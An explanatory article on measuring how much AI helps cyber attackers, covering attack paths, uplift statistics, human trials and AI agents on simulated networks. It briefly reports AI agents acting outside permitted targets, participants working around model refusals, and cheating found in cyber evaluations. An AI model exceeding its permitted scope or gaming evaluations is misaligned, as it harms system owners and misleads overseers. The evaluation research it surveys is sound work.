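# How much AI helps cyber attackers, and how defenders judge which attack paths are feasible

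## Vulnerabilities, attack paths and what uplift means

A cyber attack is an attempt to make a computer system do something its owner has not allowed, such as release data or run a stranger's program. Attacks have usually taken skill and patience, because most systems protect anything valuable with several defences. AI systems now search programs for flaws, write code to exploit them and, in some tests, carry out an entire intrusion. How much this helps an attacker depends on both the AI and the system under attack, since a flaw behind a good defence may be of no use.

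A colleague, an outside tester or an AI model might propose an attack path, such as exploiting a flaw and then using a particular account to reach customer records. Defenders then have to decide whether existing barriers would stop it. A fluent description reads much the same whether the path works or fails at the second step.

### The basic terms, in one building

An invented burglary illustrates most of the vocabulary. A thief wants a sealed file that a town archive keeps in a strongroom. Couriers leave parcels through a hatch that opens into a delivery room, and the door from that room to the corridor is meant to open only from the corridor side.

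A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone do what they should not be able to do, such as a hatch whose latch does not catch. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also counts weak procedures and internal controls as vulnerabilities, so a badly kept key register would qualify. An exploit is a working use of a vulnerability to get a forbidden result, such as climbing in through the hatch at night. Finding a flaw and exploiting it take different skills, and an attacker needs both. This distinction matters in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on one family of AI models.

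A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to limit what a program can reach, even if an attacker takes the program over. The delivery room does the same for the archive, since a thief who gets into it can reach only some parcels. NIST's *Sandbox* entry describes a sandbox in terms of permissions, meaning what an account or program may read, change or run. A sandboxed program has only essential permissions and usually cannot access the file system or the network. An exploit may still work, but MITRE's *Application Isolation and Sandboxing* (2019) explains that isolation limits the other processes and system features the attacker can then reach.

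Now suppose the inner door also has a fault and opens from the wrong side. That fault is no use to someone in the street, and the hatch leads only to parcels. Someone who uses both has an exploit chain, which combines several exploits because no single one gets past all the defences. Chains are easy to underrate because two minor flaws can add up to a serious one, while the industry's standard severity scores treat each vulnerability in isolation, as Singhal and Ou (2011) pointed out in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*. According to Epoch AI, the companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both noticed Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, combining low-severity bugs into more serious exploits.

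The caretaker's key hangs in the corridor. It opens every room, although the caretaker needs only the boiler room. The thief uses it to open the strongroom and takes the file. The thief doesn't need a faulty lock at this stage, because the key carries more permissions than the caretaker's job requires. The whole sequence from hatch to file is an attack path, which runs from the attacker's starting position to a goal and may mix exploits with stolen credentials or excess permissions.

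A path is feasible when a given attacker can carry out every step against the system as it is actually configured. If the key is in a safe, this path fails, though both flaws remain. If the attacker is a courier who is already in the delivery room, the hatch no longer matters. Judging feasibility therefore requires a threat model, a statement of who might attack, from what position, towards what goal and across which boundaries. NIST's *Measuring Security Risk in Enterprise Networks* applies the same idea to computer networks, where how far an attacker can get from a given starting location depends on the network's layout and security policy as well as the flaws in its machines.

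A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. NIST's *zero day attack* entry covers flaws in hardware and firmware as well as software. If the inner door's lock has a fault shared by every lock of that make, and the maker doesn't know about it, the archive can't order a repair, but it can still move the key. A zero-day defeats one defence, and whether the attack path still works depends on the others.

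### Two errors, and what each costs

A defender can dismiss an attack path that works. The vulnerability then stays open, probably with nobody monitoring it, while the people who rely on the system still believe that someone has checked. If an attacker uses the path, the harm often falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as customers whose data is in the database.

The opposite error is to work on an attack path that isn't feasible. Engineers lose days trying to reproduce the attack or adding an unnecessary control while a real flaw waits to be fixed. AI makes this problem worse because it makes proposed attack paths easy to produce, but people still have to check them. For curl, a heavily audited code library, Epoch AI counted one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives from Mythos Preview. The maintainers considered that a small number of false alarms, but at the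 same ratio, five thousand reports would include four thousand false positives.

Singhal and Ou wanted a measure of network risk that would guard against both over-investing in measures that do not pay off and under-investing until something terrible happens. Some commercial tools they surveyed multiply the probability that a path succeeds by the loss if it does. In an invented example, a check costs €3,000 and a break-in would cost €500,000. If the check reliably catches a working path and the repair is cheap, it pays for itself once the chance of a break-in exceeds 0.6 per cent. That threshold is low, and the decision to run the check depends heavily on how the defender estimates the probability.

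### Why "each step is unlikely" does not settle the matter

Give the four steps in the archive some invented chances of success: 50 per cent for the hatch, 30 for the inner door, 20 for getting the key and 40 for emptying the strongroom before anyone comes. The chance of the whole path is the product,

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.012,

or 1.2 per cent. Every figure after the first has to be the chance of that step given that the earlier ones succeeded. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, write the rule for an attack with necessary steps s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on as

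P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

where the upright bar means "given". Multiplying the steps' overall chances instead is safe only if the steps are independent, and often they are not. Suppose two doors in a row have the same make of lock, and one thief in five knows how to open it. Treated as independent, the pair lets through 4 per cent of thieves. In fact whoever opens the first opens the second, and the figure is 20 per cent. Murray and colleagues mention a similar effect inside networks, where a method that has moved an attacker from one machine to another may well work again on the next.

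Defenders who rule out one attack path learn little about whether an attacker can reach the goal, because there may be another path. Singhal and Ou analysed a small network with three paths from a user's workstation to a database server, two through a file server and one direct. Closing both paths through the file server would leave the database exposed through the direct one. If two paths A and B are independent, the chance that at least one works is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B), and ruling out A still leaves a chance of P(B).

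Still, 1.2 per cent sounds like a reason to move on. But it is the chance for a single try. If the attacker can try n times, with the same chance p each time and nothing carrying over between tries, all of them fail with probability (1−p)ⁿ. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1−p)ⁿ.

If the chance that a single try succeeds (p) is 0.012, the chance of at least one success is 11.4 per cent after ten tries, just over 50 per cent after 58 and 70.1 per cent after a hundred. A burglar will not get a hundred tries at the same hatch, but software might get that many if it restarts after every failure or works through a hundred companies with the same set-up.

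The formula can also mislead badly in the other direction, mainly because "1.2 per cent" can mean two things. It may describe luck, such as whether a guard walks past, in which case repeated tries do add up. Or it may describe the reviewer's doubt. Suppose everything else on the path is certain, and the reviewer thinks there is a 1.2 per cent chance that the inner door has the fault. The door then opens every time or never, so the chance of success after a hundred tries is still 1.2 per cent. If a sandbox blocks a step completely, p is zero, and more attempts don't change that. Tries can also affect each other, since the attacker may learn from a failure, which raises p, or set off an alarm, which lowers it.

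Using an average success rate also overstates what repeated attempts achieve when targets differ in difficulty. Suppose the chance of breaking in on each attempt averages 1.2 per cent across many companies, but is 2.4 per cent for half of them and zero for the rest. A hundred attempts against each would break into about 46 per cent of the companies, not the 70 per cent that the average implies, and more attempts could never raise the figure above 50 per cent. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on giving language models repeated attempts at problems, accounts for this by averaging over the whole spread of difficulties, 1 − E[(1−p)ⁿ], where E stands for the average, instead of putting one average p into the formula. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in language models making many attempts at 128 maths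 problems. The success rate on each problem climbed as the formula predicts, but the average over all of them climbed much more slowly because a small fraction of very hard problems slowed its rise.

### What uplift measures

For a given attacker and a given task, uplift in success is

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI adds ten percentage points to each of the thief's four steps. The chance per try becomes 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3.6 per cent, three times what it was. Small gains multiply along a chain. What they amount to depends on how often the thief can try:

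| Tries (invented figures) | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 11.4% | 30.7% | 19.3 points |
| 100 | 70.1% | 97.4% | 27.3 points |
| 500 | 99.8% | almost 100% | 0.2 points |

The same help can raise an attacker's chance of success by 2 percentage points, 27 points or almost nothing, depending on the number of attempts. The attacker's skill also matters, since an expert who nearly always succeeds has little room to improve. An uplift figure therefore means little without the attacker, the task and the number of attempts.

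Measuring uplift also requires specifying what AI use is being compared with. The same person can't attempt a task for the first time both with and without AI, so researchers compare groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks them to state exactly whether the comparison is with no AI at all, an older tool, or a different AI system. It also avoids the label "uplift", because the word suggests improvement when AI may make no difference or make people perform worse. According to the paper, organisations also use the term inconsistently. The think tank RAND has applied it to any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tied it to misuse by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. Two published "uplift" figures may therefore measure different things.

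Uplift is different from what a model can do alone. A model might solve most of a set of hacking tasks by itself but do little for a novice who asks it the wrong questions or doesn't trust a correct answer, while a model that fails every task alone might still get a skilled person past the one point where they were stuck. The two measures are close when a novice only has to state a goal and start the model, because the novice's chance of success is then roughly the model's own. AI companies' safety policies treat the two separately. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, identifies two typical danger thresholds in those policies: significant help to people with little expertise, and attacks that AI carries out from start to finish without human intervention.

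Speed, cost and scale need their own comparisons, in hours, money or number of targets. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. They see the main risk in a sharp fall in the cost of stages that used to be expensive, such as the search for a zero-day, which can take an expert months. Throughput uplift can matter even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 1.2 per cent chance of success, a thief who makes a hundred attempts a month with AI instead of ten without it raises the chance of at least one success that month from 11.4 to 70.1 per cent.

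Murray and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio, while the formula above uses a difference. They would describe a rise from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent as a threefold uplift rather than one of 2.4 percentage points. They estimate expected damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the loss per success. If AI raised each factor by half, expected damage would be about five times as large. They estimate that the AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of nine attack scenarios and lowered it in two, though most of their estimates came from language models simulating security experts. The two decreases are weak evidence that AI hinders attackers, because the researchers attribute them partly to how the simulated experts handled uncertainty.

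### The kinds of evidence

Only trials with people directly measure uplift to people. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a trial with 157 participants. A follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), compared AI agents with humans. Such trials are slow, the model may change during a trial, and participants in the group without AI may secretly use it.

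Capture-the-flag tasks are quicker, self-contained hacking exercises that end when the solver finds a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum notes that real attackers don't get such clear instructions, that a model may have seen published solutions in training, and that scores are hard to compare because developers equip their models with different tools. A cyber range is closer to a real intrusion because it simulates a network for a full multi-step attack, such as the 32-step attack on a corporate network in AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. However, a range may have no defenders trying to remove the intruder.

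When tests use real software, there is no worry that the flaws are artificial, but it can still be hard to tell what a new model added. Reported vulnerabilities jumped in spring 2026, and Epoch AI could not tell how much of the jump came from Mythos Preview's ability and how much from heavier spending on the search. Defenders also run such tests on their own systems, as AISI did in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*.

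Incident reports are the only evidence from real attackers and real victims, but they are incomplete. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers publish very little. Victims can report only the attacks they detect, and sometimes they don't report those. There is also no record of the same gang attacking the same company without AI, so a report can establish that an attacker used AI without showing whether the attack would have worked anyway.

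## The RAND trial of human attackers with and without AI

RAND ran a randomised trial of attackers with and without AI, a comparison that incident reports lack. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. RAND gave AI tools to half of the 157 participants, who were below the level of an expert hacker. It also compared two skill tiers, novices and "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

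Participants with and without AI worked on complete attack paths, which RAND calls attack chains. There were three paths, with tasks that involved operating in networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours, and RAND tracked their progress with a series of questions along each path. The AI models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants with AI used the models as chatbots, typing questions and reading the answers, and did the hacking themselves.

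On the easiest path, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder paths, with or without AI. Most of RAND's estimates of how much AI raised completion of a whole path were not statistically significant, so the results could plausibly reflect chance differences in who was assigned to each group.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These gains were not significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some slow novices finish, their times count in the AI group, while similar novices who failed without AI are left out of the comparison.

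### What a trial of this size can detect

An insignificant result means that the data are compatible with zero uplift. They may also be compatible with a large one. If the two tiers were equal in size, each comparison within a tier would involve about 39 people per side. Suppose, with an invented baseline, that 30 per cent of novices complete the easiest path without AI and 48 per cent complete it with AI. The standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary between repeats of the trial, is

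√(0.30 × 0.70 / 39 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 39) ≈ 0.109,

or about 11 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from roughly −3 to +39 points. It includes zero, but it also includes an uplift that would more than double the novices' completion rate. If the true uplift were exactly 18 points, a trial like this one would reach significance only about 38 per cent of the time. Getting that to 80 per cent, a common target, would take about 110 novices on each side.

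The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it is a difference between two uncertain differences. On similar assumptions, its margin of error is about 30 points in each direction. RAND calls the gap limited evidence of "skill-levelling", the pattern in which AI helps weaker performers most. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks researchers to state what an uplift experiment has the statistical power to show, especially when the sample is small. It also warns that search engines now include AI, so a control group with ordinary internet access may get some AI help. That would make the measured uplift too small.

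A larger trial would have revealed little more about AI's effect on the harder attack paths. If one person in forty finishes a path in each group, the measured uplift is zero, however much AI helped with the earlier steps. Someone who fails only at the last step counts as a failure, just like someone who never got started. A single step that almost nobody completes therefore hides improvements at the other steps. RAND recommends concentrating measurement on such bottlenecks, where a small gain could quickly produce more successful attacks.

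Novices' uplift was strongest on the early questions, which suggests that some help was hidden in this way. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to keep going rather than a steady boost at every step. The trial doesn't separate the skills from the motivation. Attackers who take longer to give up are still a problem, and RAND advises companies to keep patching known vulnerabilities and to expect more persistent attackers.

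Safeguards also held the AI group back. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. RAND therefore measured the uplift from chatbots with their safeguards on, used by people who had to work around refusals and carry out each suggestion manually.

### Whether novices gain most

An earlier trial at Meta, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), had a similar result. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with only ordinary tools such as search engines, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B as a chatbot. Novices completed 22 per cent more phases with the model and experts 6 per cent fewer. Neither change was significant, and no novice finished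 every phase of a challenge.

The Meta researchers acknowledged that their design could detect only large effects. The hour with AI always came last, so participants could reuse what they had just learned, which would make the model look better. But some sessions overran into meetings, and some participants were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers, which would make the model look worse.

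*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) avoided the ordering problem by randomising both the order of its two challenges and which one each person did with AI help. The 24 novices and 24 experts did reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. The challenges were similarly difficult, so the researchers could compare performance with and without AI. They measured each person's rate of understanding by scoring written explanations and dividing by the time taken. With chatbots and other AI features built on models from around 2024, novices' rate rose by about 98 per cent (p = 0.03), while experts' rate did not change significantly.

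Novices with AI no longer differed significantly from experts. This doesn't prove that they had caught up, just as RAND's statistically insignificant results don't prove zero uplift. Attacking a program also takes more than understanding it. Basque and colleagues found that false statements from the models sometimes harmed experts' work, particularly when they were looking for vulnerabilities.

*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in a contest run by the training company Hack The Box, with 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, while less-skilled teams did worse with them. The contest was not a randomised trial, so the teams with agents may have differed from the others in many ways. Still, it suggests that AI help doesn't always narrow skill gaps, and that its effect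 may depend on what people have to do to get the help.

### The same challenges, given to an agent

In the follow-up published in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands, look at the results and decide what to do next. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge in under an hour each, including the ones that nearly everyone in the trial had failed to solve in eight hours. Model usage cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used straightforward prompts that reflected no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they intervened minimally, to deal with processes that had hung.

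Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. Unskilled attackers used to need malicious code from better programmers even to exploit a known vulnerability, but an agent can now write and run it for them. The researchers think it is reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

The original trial measured how AI advice affects human attackers, while the follow-up measured what happens when a person delegates the attack to AI. The follow-up had no control group, but this matters less for the harder paths, because almost everyone who tried them without AI in the original trial failed. An agent that solves everything therefore implies a very large uplift on those paths.

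The follow-up is weaker evidence of what novices could do with the agent, because RAND's researchers ran it themselves and knew that each challenge had a solution. A novice would have to install the tool, state the goal and notice when a process had hung. These steps look easy, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that a chatbot can help with installation, but the follow-up did not randomly assign novices to use the agent.

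In at least one attempt, an AI model also used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues warn that if a company only partly cleans up after an intrusion, an agent may find what the last attacker left behind and get in faster, and investigators will find it harder to work out who did what.

### Advice and delegation with the same models

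Between RAND's two studies, the models improved and the person stopped carrying out the steps, so comparing the studies can't separate the effects of these two changes. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating them in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, because they used the same models both to assist people and to run autonomous agents. They held a 24-hour university hacking contest with 17 new challenges and gave 41 of its 95 competitors a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. In parallel, they ran four autonomous agents on the same challenges with the same three models.

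The best agent, running Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points in about four hours, with about $95 in model costs. That score would have put it second among the human teams. Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600, enough for third. Delegating the work to an agent can therefore produce much better results than most people get from a chat assistant, even without a newer model. But the model also matters a great deal, since the best agent scored only 1,100 with the weaker Haiku 3.5.

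The comparison isn't perfectly even. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, and humans still did better at reverse engineering. The researchers also didn't bar any group from using AI, so the contest compares two ways of using it and doesn't measure the uplift from either.

The chat logs help explain why people got less out of the models. Before the contest, most participants expected to work by trial and error, and most preferred to understand commands before running them. During it, they often pasted in a whole challenge and asked for a solution. They rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the commands that the assistant suggested, and typically returned with the output 23 seconds later. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought these users were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer. They had in effect delegated the task, but the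 AI still relied on them to relay every message, and they often left out context it needed.

AI expertise partly made up for a lack of hacking expertise. Among participants with little hacking expertise but a lot of AI expertise, 64 per cent reached middling or high scores, while 85 per cent of those with neither solved one challenge or none. "Novice" in an uplift study can therefore mean new to hacking or new to AI, and a novice hacker who is good with AI may be the more worrying kind. Tang and colleagues also found that 91 per cent of the errors caused by safeguards occurred in the logs of people new to AI, and that the autonomous agents did not have the same problems. Some of the refusals in RAND's trial may likewise have come from how people phrased their requests.

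*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports the kind of experiment that is still missing for RAND's challenges. It compared novices without AI, novices with AI, models alone and, where possible, human experts on computer-based biology tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, but on several sets of tasks the best model alone beat novices with AI. A person who gains a lot from a model's advice can therefore still do much worse than they would by handing the task to the model.

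### Delegation with a control group

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled study in which people could delegate work to AI. The researchers recruited 40 penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, and paired them by experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network and report what they found. The researchers chose the model partly because it rarely refuses requests during authorised testing, so safeguards affected this study less than they affected RAND's trial.

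They scored each confirmed finding from 1 to 8 points by severity. They also let the agent attack the network once on its own.

| Result | Testers without AI | Testers with the agent | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 26.75 (mean) | 65.95 (mean) | 76 |
| Findings | 5.6 (mean) | 15.3 (mean) | 22 |
| Findings inside the internal network | 3 of 20 testers | 13 of 20 testers | None |
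| Actions outside the permitted targets | 8 in total | 505 in total | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI had both the higher score and more findings, a statistically significant difference (adjusted p < 0.001). Only 20 testers had AI, fewer than half the number of participants in RAND's trial, but a large enough effect will show up in a small trial. Testers with AI were 50 percentage points more likely to get into the internal network. Still, the highest score, 158, came from someone working without AI, and the testers without AI made 11 high-severity or critical findings that nobody with AI made.

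The agent alone scored better than the average tester with AI but did not get past the internet-facing part of the network. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people and AI together can get deeper into a network than either can alone. One run is weak evidence for that, because an agent that gets inside half the time would still have a 50% chance of failing in a single run.

The records of what the testers did make the case more plausible. All 20 began by handing the whole task to the agent, but they then intervened 1,131 times in total, or about once every eight or nine minutes per tester. In nearly half of these interventions, the tester told the agent what to do next. The largest share of interventions came after the agent had broken into something and was trying to extend the attack. The testers seem to have kept the AI moving, whereas people in the university contest had slowed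 it down. This is probably because a contest challenge has a defined goal, while an attacker on a network has to choose one, and because the people directing the AI here were penetration testers. Novices might not know what to tell the agent to do next, so the 50-point uplift shouldn't be assumed to apply to RAND's novices.

AI also led testers to act outside the targets they had permission to attack. Fifteen of the 20 testers with AI did so at least once, compared with two of those without it, although four people accounted for 87 per cent of the out-of-scope actions. This is a serious fault in a legitimate tester. Criminals have no permitted targets, but unnecessary scans may still harm them by giving defenders more chances to detect the attack.

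### Why RAND wants tests with active defenders

The targets in RAND's challenges were vulnerable systems that did nothing to detect or expel an attacker. Sperisen and colleagues argue that such tests are close to saturation, the point at which agents solve every challenge and scores can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. They expect the same to happen soon with cyber ranges that have no defenders, including the simulated company networks that the AI Security Institute uses.

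They also argue that AI may be helping defenders, which a test with only an attacker can't measure. If AI makes break-ins easier but also helps a company spot them within minutes, the test will overstate how much the attacker gains in practice.

Detection could change the results considerably. As an invented example, suppose an attack takes 50 actions, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of alerting somebody who shuts it down. The attacker has about an 8 per cent chance (0.95⁵⁰) of getting through unnoticed. On a passive target the same attack looks certain to succeed, and an agent that tries everything is not penalised for it. Neither RAND study could have measured the effect of detection, which might be smaller if a capable agent learned to be quieter.

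Tests with defenders are harder to build and more expensive, and Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the defenders' skill. An agent that gets past an inexperienced team without AI may not get past a skilled team with AI, so anyone reporting an uplift figure from such a test would have to describe the defenders as carefully as the attacker.

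## The AI Security Institute's first simulated company networks

AISI, which commissioned RAND's trial, also tests AI agents on simulated company networks with no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues expected agents to saturate this kind of test. As of March 2026, no model had completed an attack on either of AISI's first two cyber ranges. By May, one model had completed attacks on both.

### Two networks and their planted routes

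The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines divided into four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. The attacker starts with access to the network, which security testers call assumed compromise, and so does not have to break in from outside.

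AISI now estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Its estimate in March 2026 was 14 hours, so these estimates are a rough guide to difficulty.

Both ranges have a planted route, an attack path that the builders made by choosing vulnerabilities and arranging them so that each step prepares the next. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5 describes these vulnerabilities as weaknesses common in working systems, including unpatched software, misconfigurations and reused credentials. The agent has to find the route itself, but there is one to find, so it is always worth continuing to search. A real network may have no way through, or several that nobody planned. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a later AISI range with no planted route.

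AISI scores an attempt by the number of steps the agent completes along the route. This gives partial credit to an agent that fails near the end, but the steps are not equally hard. The best attempt in the March 2026 study completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 per cent. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 6 hours for those steps, out of 14 for the whole route, or 43 per cent.

Scores can also mislead if an agent gets its result in a way the testers didn't intend. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

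### From no full solution to six in ten

The March study compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI capped each attempt at a set number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With a limit of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no attempt got past the third.

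Claude Mythos Preview, which also wrote working exploits for real software, was the first model to complete The Last Ones in full. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a later version of the model.

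| Reported | Model tested | The Last Ones, full solutions | Cooling Tower, full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Seven models released from August 2024 to February 2026 | None | None |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | None |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, before launch | 1 of 10 | None |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not reported |

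Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to establish how much the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint improved at The Last Ones. The older checkpoint solved the range three times and the newer one six times. If two equally good models solved it nine times in twenty attempts between them, their results would differ by at least that much about 37 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5's rise from one to three could also be due to chance. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint probably was better, because it also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

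The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 steps on The Last Ones, or about 220 over ten attempts. The three full solutions account for 96 of those steps, so the seven failures averaged about 18. Mythos Preview's predecessor, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 with the same token limit. Mythos Preview's failed attempts therefore got little further than a typical Opus 4.6 attempt, and much of the improvement came from the three attempts that succeeded.

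On a route this long, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the completion rate. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, an agent that completed each one 96.3 per cent of the time would finish 30 per cent of its attempts. Raising that to 98.4 per cent would double the completion rate to 60 per cent. The real steps differ in difficulty, but their success rates still multiply, which explains how models can go from almost no full solutions to frequent ones within months.

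Mythos Preview's April failure on Cooling Tower revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. Anyone who concluded from the failure that industrial systems were safe from AI would have had to revise that view a month later, even though no new model had been released.

### Why a low token limit can hide a feasible path

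Agents get further when they can use more tokens. In the March study, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59 per cent, and the gains had not levelled off. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill for this.

The relationship is roughly log-linear, which means that each doubling of the tokens adds about the same amount to the score. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes the same pattern for success rates on shorter hacking tasks. As a formula,

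score ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens),

where b is the gain from each doubling and a sets the starting level. Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens to about 16 at 100 million. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so b was roughly 1.9 steps.

At that rate, the other 16 steps would have needed more than eight further doublings, or several hundred times as many tokens. A 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so a full solution might have cost tens of thousands of dollars. It might also have been impossible, since the trend is an average and may not continue. Mythos Preview sometimes finished the route within the original limit.

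A token limit can rule out any chance of completing a single long attack. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Suppose a tester gives an agent ten attempts of 10 million tokens each. That uses as many tokens as one attempt of 100 million, but if the route needs at least 30 million, all ten will fail, and so will any further attempts at the same limit. A defender reading the result could dismiss an attack path that the same model would complete with a higher limit.

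Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token limit cuts off the hardest ones first. AISI compared hacking and software tasks and found that an agent typically uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. When the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, models solved about another 8 per cent of AISI's shorter hacking tasks.

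These budgets are affordable for an attacker. With a 50-million-token limit, AISI's shorter tasks cost about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. Testing is expensive mainly because evaluators repeat many tasks many times. To decide when to stop an attempt, AISI and the security company Irregular use cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high when the token limit is too low for many attempts to succeed. It falls as a higher limit lets more of them finish, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that can no longer succeed because of an earlier mistake.

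### Cyber time horizons

AISI tracks progress over time with a different measure, the cyber time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 per cent time horizon of 16 minutes. It could therefore be expected to succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble those in AISI's tests. The model itself might take more or less time.

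The measure comes from AISI's suite of short, self-contained hacking tasks, because two cyber ranges are too few to fit a trend. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the human time. In its simplest form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the expert's time, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The success rate is 80 per cent when (t/h)ᵏ equals one quarter. If h is two hours and k is 1, to take invented values, the model has a 50 per cent horizon of two hours but an 80 per cent horizon of only 30 minutes. Horizons are comparable only at the same reliability.

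In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The first rate would multiply the horizon by about 2.8 in a year and the second by about 5.9. The horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above even the faster trend. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend.

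The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving out a single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from the software-engineering results of METR, a research non-profit. But the most recent horizons are very uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Few of the six have human timings, and the longest takes 12 hours.

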